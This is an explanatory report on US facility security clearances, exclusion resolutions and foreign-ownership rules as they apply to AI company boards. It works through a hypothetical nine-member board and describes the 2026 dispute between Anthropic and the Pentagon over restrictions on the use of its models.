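# Facility Security Clearances, Foreign-Ownership Rules and the Boards of AI Companies

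## What a facility clearance is and where the company board comes in

A facility clearance is the US government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. Any company that does classified work for the government, including an AI company, needs one before its employees may see the material. Most of the rules for getting a clearance concern protecting secrets, but the government also looks at who owns and directs the company. It may require a background investigation of some directors and let the board pass an exclusion resolution for others, which formally records that a named person will have no access to classified information.

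Under corporate law, a director whom the board has excluded from classified information is still answerable, along with the rest of the board, for how managers run the company, including the work that the director is not allowed to see. Some AI companies have made this problem worse by giving the board, or a separate body that picks directors, the job of making sure the company keeps its safety promises. Whichever body has that job can hardly judge a use of the company's models that it is not allowed to know about.

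The detailed requirements are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, where a facility clearance is usually called an "entity eligibility determination".

### Classification levels and need-to-know

The government classifies information at three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials authorized in writing can originally classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. A company's engineers can only carry an existing classification over into the new documents they write, so the company does not choose which parts of a contract are secret from its own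 board.

Some information is subject to controls beyond those for its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information concerns intelligence sources and methods, special access programmes apply stricter rules to particularly sensitive projects, and Restricted Data covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to any of these categories. The authority in charge of each one decides separately who gets access.

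A clearance at the right level does not by itself entitle anyone to read a particular document. Under NISPOM, a company may give an employee access to classified information only if the government has found the employee eligible, the employee has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the employee has a need-to-know. Someone who already lawfully holds the information must make that last judgement, by finding that the recipient requires it for "tasks or services essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract" or programme.

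This definition matters for directors because it does not mention supervising the company. One could argue that a director who must approve a contract's risks performs a task essential to it. A strict security officer could reply that the engineers would finish the job without the director's opinion. Either reading fits the wording, so a director with a Top Secret clearance may still have no way to insist on seeing the work.

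"Access" means the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, so a director who sits in the room while colleagues discuss a secret project has had access to it, even if the director never opened a file.

### Personal clearance, facility clearance and permission to store

People new to the subject often confuse three separate approvals. A personal clearance is a decision that an individual is eligible, on security grounds, to see information up to a certain level. A facility clearance is the corresponding decision about an organisation. Despite the name, it normally covers a legal entity, such as a corporation or partnership, and only sometimes a particular site. The third approval is for storage. A company with a facility clearance may keep classified material on its premises only if the government has also approved its safeguards, meaning the safes, rooms and alarms.

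Many cleared companies never get the third approval or want it. Their employees do the classified work at government sites or at another contractor's. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, puts the total number of cleared facilities at more than 12,500. Officials told the auditors that roughly 8,000 facilities have access to classified information only at other sites, which is well over half the total if both figures are for the same date.

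Approved space is scarce. Industry representatives complained in March 2026 that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). In September the Pentagon announced about 50 mobile secure rooms for companies that have none of their own (Edwards, *Pentagon Unveils Secure Space Network*, 2026). A company may therefore do its classified work outside its own offices, and a director who visited all of them could see no sign of it.

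### Who decides what

Five agencies share responsibility for the system: the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025), the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. A company will mostly deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which processes facility clearances for the Pentagon and inspects the companies that hold them. An under secretary at the Pentagon sets policy. DCSA also does this work for other parts of the government (DCSA 2026). GAO counts 35 of them and estimates that DCSA covers 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts.

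The contracting agency is the government body that decides its contract requires access to classified information. It sponsors the company for a clearance if the company has none, and supplies guidance on which facts about the work are classified. A director who wants to know whether the government will let the board hear more about a project has better reason to ask the contracting agency, which knows what the work is for, than DCSA, whose main concern is preventing leaks.

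The Director of National Intelligence controls access to intelligence sources and methods, and the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control access to information in their nuclear programmes. An AI company that wins work from an intelligence agency may therefore hold a facility clearance from DCSA and still need a further access decision before its engineers can start. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can also remove a special access programme from DCSA's oversight.

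Government inspectors from DCSA check whether a company protects classified information as NISPOM requires. They do not assess whether the work is wise, or consistent with what the company has promised its shareholders and the public, so their reviews do not replace oversight by a board that cannot see the work. DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, but coverage is thin. In 2023, according to GAO, DCSA estimated that it had the resources to carry out the required oversight of only about 25 to 30 percent of the cleared industrial base. Its spending and staff have grown since then, though the Pentagon did not adopt the larger expansion that DCSA proposed.

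### What a board does, and why votes matter

A board of directors, usually elected by the shareholders, has final responsibility for a company. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and supervises the rest. Executive directors also work as managers, unlike non-executive directors. An independent director is a non-executive with no significant business or personal tie to the company or its managers, though the exact test varies with the stock exchange and the company's own documents. A voting share gives its owner a say in who sits on the board. Some companies issue some shares with ten votes each and others with none, so a shareholder's percentage of the votes can differ greatly from the percentage of the company they own.

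A company's board is normally responsible for everything the company does. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies because they are incorporated there, puts the whole business under the board's direction, and Delaware courts let shareholders sue directors who made no good-faith effort to learn about serious risks. Corporate law has no general exception for secret work, but security law creates one in practice by controlling what individual directors may know.

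NISPOM gives the board a role at two points. The first is when officials are excluded from access to classified information. The people a company must list for the government include officials with authority to influence its management or its classified contracts, and these can include directors. The government may require these officials to obtain clearances or allow the company to exclude them. If it allows exclusion, the board must pass a resolution excluding them and send the government a copy. The senior management official, who is accountable for the cleared company's operations, is the one person required to remain fully informed about its classified operations. In the rule's general procedures, then, the board's main role is to record which of its own members will not have access to classified information.

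Ownership matters because whoever holds the votes can choose directors, and directors can give orders to managers. The rule therefore defines voting securities by the right to elect directors, and treats the owner of a majority of them as the company's parent. When a foreign investor holds the votes, the government considers whether that investor could reach classified information or disrupt classified work. If so, it may demand a mitigation agreement, which limits the foreign owner's power or access.

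### Where the rules came from

Before the 1990s, about 21 agencies each set their own requirements for contractors, and a company with several contracts might need different types of safe for the same kind of document, according to the preamble to the final rule in the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). In April 1990 President George Bush asked for a study of a single system. This led to the National Archives' *Executive Order 12829* (1993), which he signed in January 1993. The order set up the National Industrial Security Program and required the Secretary of Defense to issue an operating manual for it.

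Two features of that order still affect company boards. First, it was meant to make companies protect secrets to a standard equivalent to the executive branch's. That standard is sensible for safes and background checks, but a government department has no shareholders or board of directors, and the order contains no guidance on how a company's directors should oversee work they cannot see. Second, the order left the intelligence and nuclear agencies' authority over their own information intact, which is why several agencies still control access under the "single" programme.

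Clinton (1993), in *Executive Order 12885*, gave the Pentagon more time to write the manual. Once issued, it bound companies through the security agreements and contracts they signed. In December 2020 the Pentagon published the manual as a federal regulation, which took effect on 24 February 2021 and gave contractors six months to comply. Joining the programme is still voluntary, according to the handbook that new applicants receive, DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021), but a company that stays out will get no access to classified information. Companies under DCSA also sign an agreement that either side can end on 30 days' notice. A board that knows very little about the classified work can therefore still decide that the company should give it up, subject to the company's obligations under its contracts.

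The rules may change again soon. The Information Security Oversight Office recorded that, at the March 2026 meeting, industry members announced proposals for a "NISP 2.0" and DCSA had a new facility clearance handbook in draft. One member also complained that industry was still waiting for formal guidance on executive orders, dating back to January 2025, that had removed the clearances of former senior intelligence officials, some of whom sit on company boards. If a company relies on one director to understand its classified work, the government can end that director's access without the company having any say.

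### The example company

The worked examples all use one invented business, "the example company", a Delaware public benefit corporation that develops AI models and has 4,000 employees. A public benefit corporation is like an ordinary for-profit company in most respects, but its charter names a public benefit. The directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct.

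The company's board has nine members: the chief executive, the president and seven non-executives. An outside safety trust, which exists to keep the company to its stated mission, chose three of the non-executives.

| Directors | US citizens | Not US citizens | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chief executive and president | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Non-executives chosen by the safety trust | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Other non-executives | 3 | 1 | 4 |
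| Whole board | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The company's foreign shareholding passes through three stages:

1. A sovereign fund, meaning an investment fund that belongs to a foreign government, holds 6% of the votes and has no board seat.
2. The same fund holds 20% of the votes and has the right to name one director.
3. A foreign company holds 55% of the votes, which makes it the example company's parent under the rule.

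Suppose that at the first stage an agency hires the company to adapt a model for a Secret network inside a government building. The company needs a Secret facility clearance, and each engineer on the team needs a Secret personal clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need-to-know. The company needs no approval to store classified material if all of it stays in the government building. Suppose also that one of the safety trust's three directors, a US citizen, already has a Secret clearance from other work. She still cannot read the team's classified reports unless someone who lawfully holds them decides that she needs them for the contract, and wanting to know whether the model is safe may not be enough.

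## Deciding whether an AI company needs its own clearance

An AI company needs a facility clearance when its employees need access to classified information for work the company has agreed to do. Selling a model that the military uses for classified work does not by itself create that need. The company can give the finished model to a contractor that already has a clearance, which can install and run it without telling the developer anything about the work. Whether the company needs its own clearance depends on who will operate the model and who will see what its users type.

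NISPOM, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also covers accidental access. It applies to work that requires no classified knowledge if reasonable physical measures cannot stop the worker from seeing or hearing classified information. For example, an engineer who visits a secure room only to repair a server may need a clearance if nobody can blank the screens.

### Supplying a model through a cleared partner

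Anthropic's Claude models came to be used in classified work this way. Defence and intelligence agencies began using them in November 2024 through Palantir, a defence software company, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. These models can analyse Top Secret documents.

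A later lawsuit made an unusual amount about this arrangement public. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only provides the model, either to the Pentagon or to its main contractor. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or switch off a model in use. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic's role is to respond to their feedback.

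Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch". Anthropic had a motive to stress how little control it has, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage military systems. But the government did not rebut the company's evidence.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The board of a company that supplies a model this way can decide the terms, but it has to rely on the customer's assurance that they are being followed.

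Asking questions can also count against a company. An Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon software vendor on the use of Anthropic's technology in a particular operation. The Pentagon later listed this "questioning" among its reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk, although Anthropic's chief executive had already confirmed that the company had no objection to the use.

### A direct agreement with cleared staff

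OpenAI announced a different arrangement on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It provides its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software around them, including programs called classifiers that flag forbidden uses. Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI expects this arrangement to let it verify independently that nobody uses its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions.

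If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, the company will know far more about how its models are used than Anthropic did. However, the contract clauses OpenAI published concern permitted uses. None gives the company a right to inspect classified logs, or to tell directors without clearances what its engineers found. Two days later, OpenAI added that it would not provide its services to Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency without a new agreement.

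The announcement does not mention whether OpenAI holds a facility clearance. The presence of cleared staff suggests that it does, because NISPOM bars a contractor's employees from classified information until the company itself is cleared. But the rule also lets agencies give individuals access outside the industrial programme, so an agency could in principle brief a chief executive whose company has no clearance.

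### Testing by government staff

Government staff may also use a model in a classified setting just to test what it can do. In 2024 Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to work with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

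The developer does not necessarily need a clearance for such tests. Officials can write the questions, run the model and send back a general warning. But if the developer wants to know which classified question the model answered and why the answer was dangerous, someone at the company needs access to classified information.

### Finding a sponsor and meeting the conditions

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under section 117.9 of NISPOM in the Code of Federal Regulations, a contracting agency or a contractor with a current clearance must sponsor the company. The sponsor can do this at any stage of a contract, including bidding, but only if the company needs access to classified information to take part. An AI company that only hopes to win military work in the future does not qualify.

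The company must exist under the laws of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia, an organised US territory or a recognised tribe. It must be located in the United States or its territories. It needs a record of integrity in its business dealings and enough cleared employees to run its security programme. Three of its officials must hold clearances: the senior management official, the facility security officer and the person responsible for guarding against insider threats. Even then, the government can refuse if it considers the company an unacceptable risk.

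A prime contractor, the company that signs directly with the government, needs a clearance even if only its subcontractors will have access to classified information, and its clearance must be at least as high as theirs. An AI company that signs a classified contract therefore needs its own clearance even if it hires a cleared firm to run the model. If the cleared firm signs the contract and buys the model from the AI company, the AI company may not need a clearance, though the engineers might do the same work in both cases.

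Under section 117.9(m), an agency can also ask for a limited clearance that covers a single, narrowly defined contract or circumstance. Companies under foreign influence have a separate kind of limited clearance. The agency must describe a compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited and formally accept the risk. The limits apply to every employee, including US citizens. DCSA will verify the clearance only to the agency that requested it, so the company cannot show it to another customer. The clearance ends when the agency no longer needs it.

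A limited clearance might suit an AI company that expects only one classified project. But the company must still meet the other conditions for a facility clearance, so the government will look at its owners and directors.

The table applies these rules to the example company.

| How the model reaches classified use | Does the example company need a facility clearance? | What its employees learn |
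|---|---|---|
| A cleared contractor buys the model and runs it | No, if no employee has access | Whatever unclassified feedback the contractor passes on |
| The company signs a contract for classified work | Yes, even if only a subcontractor has access | What each cleared employee needs for the contract |
| An agency requests a limited clearance for one project | Yes, a limited one | Only information within the limits set for that project |
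| Government staff test the model themselves | No, if the results come back unclassified | The unclassified results |

Suppose the example company begins by selling its model to a cleared contractor. Six months later, the model starts giving wrong answers on the Secret network, and the contractor cannot reproduce the fault anywhere else. The contractor wants one of the company's engineers to come and look at the actual prompts. The engineer needs access to do this, so the company needs a facility clearance. The contractor can sponsor the clearance, but the engineer will probably not be able to investigate the fault until it is granted.

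### How long it takes, and the plan for start-ups

Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. This is one case at the highest clearance level, so it is a poor guide to how long a Secret clearance would take. DCSA can grant an interim clearance, at its sole discretion, while investigations continue.

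The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, wants to make it easier for small companies to get security clearances. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) describes its plan to offer low-cost prototype contracts in a chosen field of technology. A start-up would apply by describing its products, perhaps with a product roadmap. The unit would take it through the clearance process and, if DCSA approved, hold the clearance for a fixed period, probably longer than a year.

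The plan addresses a circular problem. A start-up may need classified briefings to learn what the military wants, but without a contract in prospect it has nobody to sponsor it for a clearance. The new contract would give the company a sponsor before it had won any large order. DCSA would still decide who gets a clearance.

DCSA's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, also said that the agency had cut processing time for such companies by a factor of five to six by running its checks in parallel and using automation. He didn't give the original processing time, but if it had been Anthropic's 18 months, the new one would be three to four months. An AI start-up's board may therefore have to decide which directors will have access before the company has any large classified contract to oversee.

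### What can become classified inside an AI company

Once a company has access, it will hold both classified and unclassified material, sometimes from the same project. Staff carry over the government's classifications from classified source documents, a classification guide or the contract's security specification.

Briefings are the simplest case. If an official tells an engineer a classified fact, the engineer's notes on it are classified too.

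The classification of prompts and logs depends on what users typed. An analyst who pastes a Secret report into a model creates a Secret prompt, and the model's summary of the report will normally be Secret too. A log that stores either one needs the same protection. This affects safety because a developer would look for misuse in the logs. A count of the prompts the model refused might be unclassified, but that would depend on the contracting agency's guidance.

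Whether evaluation results will be classified is harder to predict. A score on a public coding test does not become classified just because an official ran the test. But a result showing how well a model plans a particular military operation may be classified, because it could reveal the operation or a weakness in the military system built around the model. The company may then know that its model failed a test but be unable to tell its own safety staff which test.

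The weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, probably become classified if the company trains the model on classified data, because someone might be able to extract that data from them. This is an inference from the ordinary rule on derived material, since NISPOM's definition of classified information has no special provision for this case. A model that only reads classified documents is different. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that deployed Claude models are static and do not change on their own. If one of them read a Top Secret file, the file's contents would therefore remain in the logs but not in the weights.

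Anthropic described a version of Claude that was fine-tuned (given extra training) for classified networks. This does not mean the training data was classified.

### Why a powerful model is not automatically classified

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an official can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as military plans or intelligence activities, and its disclosure must threaten identifiable damage to national security. A model that a company trained with its own money and data fails the first test, however dangerous it is. If the government paid for the model or supplied secret data for it, the model could pass that test.

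The main exception is data on the design of nuclear weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if the government doesn't own it and no official has classified it. As the Act is written, a privately built model that generated a genuine weapon design could produce Restricted Data in an ordinary office. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows the Act to reach that far. In 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

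Patents are the other exception, although the restriction is a secrecy order rather than a classification. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. The government need not own any part of the invention. A company that never applies for a patent would not normally encounter this law.

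A recent case shows how far companies can restrict information without classification. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, and they are withholding their methods.

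The statement does not mention classification, and the companies describe the restrictions on access as their own. This is consistent with the executive order if the companies made the discoveries themselves, without government data or money. The government could still classify its own assessment of which military systems are exposed, and anything it shared with the companies from that assessment would also be classified. As long as the companies' own findings remain unclassified, security law does not stop either board from asking to see them.

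### Who supplies classified networks now

Until the spring of 2026, Claude was the only AI system that the Pentagon permitted in classified settings. By early May, SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google had signed agreements allowing their models to be used in classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that users of Maven, Palantir's military data system, were working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform also carries commercial models, but it is unclassified, so a company's presence there doesn't show whether it has a clearance.

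The agreements do not show which of the seven companies hold their own facility clearances, since a cleared partner might run the model. Companies also have a reason not to disclose a clearance, because NISPOM forbids them to use it for advertising, except in notices for jobs that require one. Anthropic's clearance is on the public record because of its lawsuit.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

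The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, during negotiations between the Pentagon and Anthropic over GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to concede, and it refused.

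On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. The formal letters followed in early March, under two different laws. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued on Anthropic's behalf that the label affected customers only where they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and by September Michael said the move off Anthropic's models was about 90 percent complete.

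The courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under two laws. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation under one of the laws was invalid. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear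 the case.

The designation is a separate decision from the facility clearance. When Anthropic sued in March, its employees still held the clearances they needed for classified work. But a company keeps a facility clearance only while it needs access to classified information. When that need ends, DCSA can end the clearance administratively after consulting the contracting agencies. Under that rule, if no other classified work required the clearance, Anthropic could lose it without any finding that it had mishandled classified information, though no such loss has been reported.

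## Sorting directors and officers into cleared and excluded

A company with a sponsor must next give the government a list of its key management personnel, meaning the officers, directors and owners who could influence the company or its classified work. Everyone on the list needs either a clearance or a formal exclusion from classified information. The eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the online text of the relevant part of NISPOM, sets out the steps.

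Under DCSA's 2021 handbook, a new applicant has 20 days from its welcome email to submit its corporate documents, including any exclusion resolutions, and 45 days to submit the background questionnaires of the people who need clearances. A board that has not planned for this may have less than three weeks to decide which members to exclude from knowledge of the company's government work.

### Three officials who always need clearances

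The senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider-threat official must hold clearances at the same level as the facility clearance. All three must be US citizens, barring exceptional circumstances. One employee can fill more than one of these roles, so a small start-up may need fewer than three people.

DCSA identifies a company's senior management official from the company's governing documents. In a corporation, this is typically the chief executive or president, according to a DCSA briefing for small businesses (2024). An AI company therefore can't simply give the title to a deputy who already has a clearance.

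The senior management official appoints the other two officials in writing, and must make sure that the company has a working system of security controls. The official must also make decisions based on classified threat reports. Before 2021, this person could delegate responsibility for the security programme to another employee. The current rule ended that practice, according to the law firm Blank Rome's note *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, and DCSA has signalled that it will hold these officials accountable.

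The one person who must stay fully informed about the classified work is the senior management official, usually the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to supervise.

Each year the senior management official also certifies to the government that the company has inspected its own security programme and briefed the other key management personnel on the results. The rule makes no exception for excluded directors, who still count as key management personnel. They should therefore hear how well the company protects classified information, though the briefing need not cover what the classified work is for.

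### Who else goes on the list

The rule requires the company to list anyone else who holds a majority interest in it or who has direct or indirect authority to influence its management or its classified contracts. The company can propose whom to exclude, but DCSA's representative makes the final decision.

DCSA starts with the bylaws. A corporation must list all its directors and officers, and DCSA can add people whom the board never formally appointed if they have significant control. DCSA gives the example of someone with authority to manage classified contracts day to day, which at an AI company could be an engineer who runs the deployment team. A vice president of marketing whom the bylaws do not mention and who cannot commit the company to anything probably stays off the list.

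The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), the manual that DCSA follows when it processes clearances, requires the chair of a corporation's board to hold a clearance at the level of the facility clearance. NISPOM's section on key management personnel does not mention the chair. If the bylaws let directors take turns as chair, everyone who could fill the post needs a clearance, although the company only has to wait for the current chair's. If the post is empty, a majority of the directors need clearances, according to DCSA's 2024 briefing, which on a nine-member board means five people instead of one.

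The table gives DCSA's usual treatment of each position.

| Position in a corporation | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Chief executive and president | Clearance |
| Chair of the board | Clearance |
| Vice chair who may stand in for the chair | Clearance |
| Other directors | Exclusion, unless they have unusual authority or their duties require access |
| Chief operating officer who directly controls classified contracts | Clearance |
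| Corporate secretary and treasurer | Exclusion, unless their duties require access |
| Individual shareholder | No clearance for holding shares alone, but a clearance if the shareholder has significant control |

It is hard to determine which shareholders need a clearance, because the Department of Defense manual requires one for any shareholder who, in DCSA's judgement, exercises management authority over the facility. An owner who tells the engineers what to build probably exercises that authority, regardless of the bylaws, while one who only votes for directors once a year probably does not.

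Directors who are not US citizens can serve on the board of a cleared company, but under the manual only citizens are eligible for clearances, so the board must exclude the other directors from access to classified information.

### The two promises in an exclusion resolution

The rule prescribes the wording of the resolution. The board declares that the named person "will not require" and "will not have" access to classified information, and that the company can effectively exclude them from it. The board also declares that the person does not hold a position that would let them "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices in the performance of classified contracts".

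The company can keep the promise about access with ordinary precautions, such as separate meetings and locked rooms. But with the words "will not require", the board has also put on record that the director can do the job without classified information. If the director later asks to see some, a security officer can cite the board's resolution as a reason to refuse.

The official texts differ on the promise about position. In DCSA's model resolution, the board resolves that the excluded people "shall not affect adversely" the company's policies or practices on classified contracts. Read literally, this covers only conduct, so a director who had the power to affect them adversely could comply by not using it. The rule is stricter because it requires the board to declare that the director's position does not give them that power. The Department of Defense manual leaves this point out of its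 model wording but makes it a condition of exclusion. A company should satisfy the rule's version, since a federal regulation outranks a handbook.

None of these documents defines "adversely affect". The closest thing to guidance is two examples in a guide attached to DCSA's handbook. A chief operating officer who directly controls the daily running of classified contracts must have a clearance. The company can exclude a corporate secretary who does not need classified information and holds no other post that would let them affect the overall business or the classified contracts.

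The handbook treats most directors as people the board can exclude, even though it lists choosing the chief executive and setting strategy among directors' powers. Under the reasoning about the secretary, those powers would make it hard to justify excluding any director. A likely explanation is that DCSA looks at what someone can do alone. An ordinary director has one vote among many, whereas the handbook describes a chair who settles deadlocks and makes sure managers carry out company policy. This is an inference from the examples, and DCSA is not bound by it.

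### A director with the power to halt a project

Suppose the example company's charter lets one of the trust's directors, acting alone, suspend any use of a model for 30 days if she thinks it is unsafe. If the company sells the model for classified work, can the board exclude her?

The company could argue that stopping a faulty model improves the performance of the contract, so the effect is not adverse, or that the phrase covers only harm to security. Both arguments are risky because the resolution refers to the performance of classified contracts. An agency that loses its model for 30 days in the middle of an operation is likely to call that adverse, even if the director had a good reason.

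If DCSA refuses the exclusion, she needs a clearance, and the government gains a say over who holds the company's emergency brake. It might deny her the clearance because of foreign contacts or past drug use, even if it has no objection to her views on safety. The company would then have to take away her power, replace her or give up the facility clearance. If she were not a US citizen, the company would face that choice at once, because she could not get a clearance and the board could not truthfully sign the resolution.

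One argument for clearing her is that she would be eligible to see the work she can stop, if she also had a need-to-know. But she could use that power on classified projects only while the government kept her clearance in force.

Careful drafting can reduce the conflict. If only a majority of the board can suspend a model, no single director holds the power, which fits DCSA's treatment of ordinary directors. A right to veto contracts before the company signs them is also easier to defend, because there is no classified contract to disrupt yet. The company could instead exempt classified work from the director's power, but that would remove the check on the work outsiders can see least.

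The examples in DCSA's guide do not cover safety vetoes, so a company should ask about them before it finalizes its charter. Under the rule, a contractor can ask its security agency for an interpretation. It can also request a waiver, but it must explain in writing why compliance is impractical or unreasonable, propose other protective measures and suggest how long the waiver should last. It can't act on the waiver until the agency approves it.

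### Partial and temporary exclusion

A board can exclude a director or officer from a higher level of classified information while letting them keep access to a lower level. Suppose the example company moves from a Secret to a Top Secret facility clearance, and one non-executive director has a Secret clearance for her work on the board. If DCSA agrees, the board can exclude her from Top Secret information while she keeps her access to Secret information. The board must still declare that her position would not let her adversely affect the Top Secret contracts. The chair and the three officials who always need clearances cannot be excluded this way, because their clearances must match the company's level.

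The rule's wording for partial exclusion has a blank for "Secret" or "Top Secret", but not for sensitive compartmented information or special access programmes, which require separate access decisions. A director may therefore hold a Top Secret clearance and need no exclusion resolution, yet know nothing about the company's most sensitive contracts.

Temporary exclusion covers the period while someone waits for a clearance. An older government form, *Temporary Exclusion Resolution*, is much simpler than the permanent version. An eligible member of the key management personnel signs it, and it bars the named person from all classified information until the government decides on their eligibility. The form contains no promise about the person's power, so it is suitable for someone such as a newly elected chair. However, DCSA rarely considers temporary exclusion for people who must hold clearances,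 so a company electing a new chair cannot assume that DCSA will agree to it.

### Separating a parent from its subsidiary

A company can also put its classified work into a subsidiary. The parent then needs no facility clearance, provided it doesn't need classified information and formally excludes itself. If it needs information only at a lower level than the subsidiary, it can get a clearance at that level and exclude itself from anything higher. When DCSA decides that the immediate parent should be excluded, every company above the parent must go through the same process unless that company needs access itself.

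The parent's board must resolve that the parent will have no access and must delegate authority to the subsidiary. The subsidiary's board must acknowledge this in its own resolution. The parent must also complete the SF 328, the form companies use to declare foreign interests, and report later changes that could affect the subsidiary's eligibility.

How much authority a parent delegates to its subsidiary matters a great deal to an AI company with a safety mission. Under the Department of Defense manual, the subsidiary acts independently in matters that relate to safeguarding classified information. The model resolution for corporations in DCSA's handbook goes further, giving the subsidiary full authority to act "completely independent" of the parent in performing classified contracts as well. A parent that signs this version gives up its say over how the subsidiary carries out the work, as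 well as how it safeguards classified information. The handbook's version for a parent that owns a limited liability company covers only safeguarding. A parent that wants to keep some control over how the government uses its models should ask DCSA to accept the narrower wording.

With a subsidiary, the parent's directors don't need clearances just because they sit on the parent's board, so the example company could keep all nine in place. But none of the nine would have access as a director of the parent. The model resolution excludes the parent's officers and directors "as such", which suggests that one of them could still obtain access through a separate post at the subsidiary.

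### Counting votes on the nine-member board

Now suppose the example company does the classified work itself. Its chair is one of the four non-executives whom the safety trust did not choose. The chief executive, the president and the chair have clearances, and the board excludes the other six directors.

All three of the trust's directors are among the six. One of them already has a Secret clearance from other work, but DCSA expects companies to exclude directors whose duties do not require access, even if they would be eligible for it.

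Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the whole board must be present for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. The example company therefore needs five directors for a quorum. If the six excluded directors leave the room during a classified briefing, the remaining three can discuss it but are too few to act as the board.

When all nine directors attend, a motion needs five votes, so the three cleared directors need support from at least two colleagues who do not know the classified facts. When only five attend, the minimum for a quorum, three votes are enough, and the cleared directors could pass a motion over the objections of the two excluded directors present. Delaware also lets bylaws lower the quorum to one third of the board. Under such a bylaw, the three cleared directors could meet alone, and two of them could pass a motion.

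Directors named in an exclusion resolution keep their votes. The six excluded directors are a majority, so together they could dismiss the chief executive or decide to give up the facility clearance. That power is hard to reconcile with the promise that none of them can adversely affect classified contracts. The resolution covers the directors as individuals, and the promise is easier to defend for each of them than for all six together.

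The next table adds cleared directors, on the assumption that the cleared directors vote together.

| Directors with clearances | Excluded | Can the cleared directors form a quorum alone? | Excluded directors' votes needed when all nine attend | Trust directors with clearances |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 3: both executives and the chair | 6 | No | 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 4: the same, plus one trust director | 5 | No | 1 | 1 of 3 |
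| 5: the same, plus a second trust director | 4 | Yes | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| 7: every US citizen on the board | 2 | Yes | 0 | 2 of 3 |

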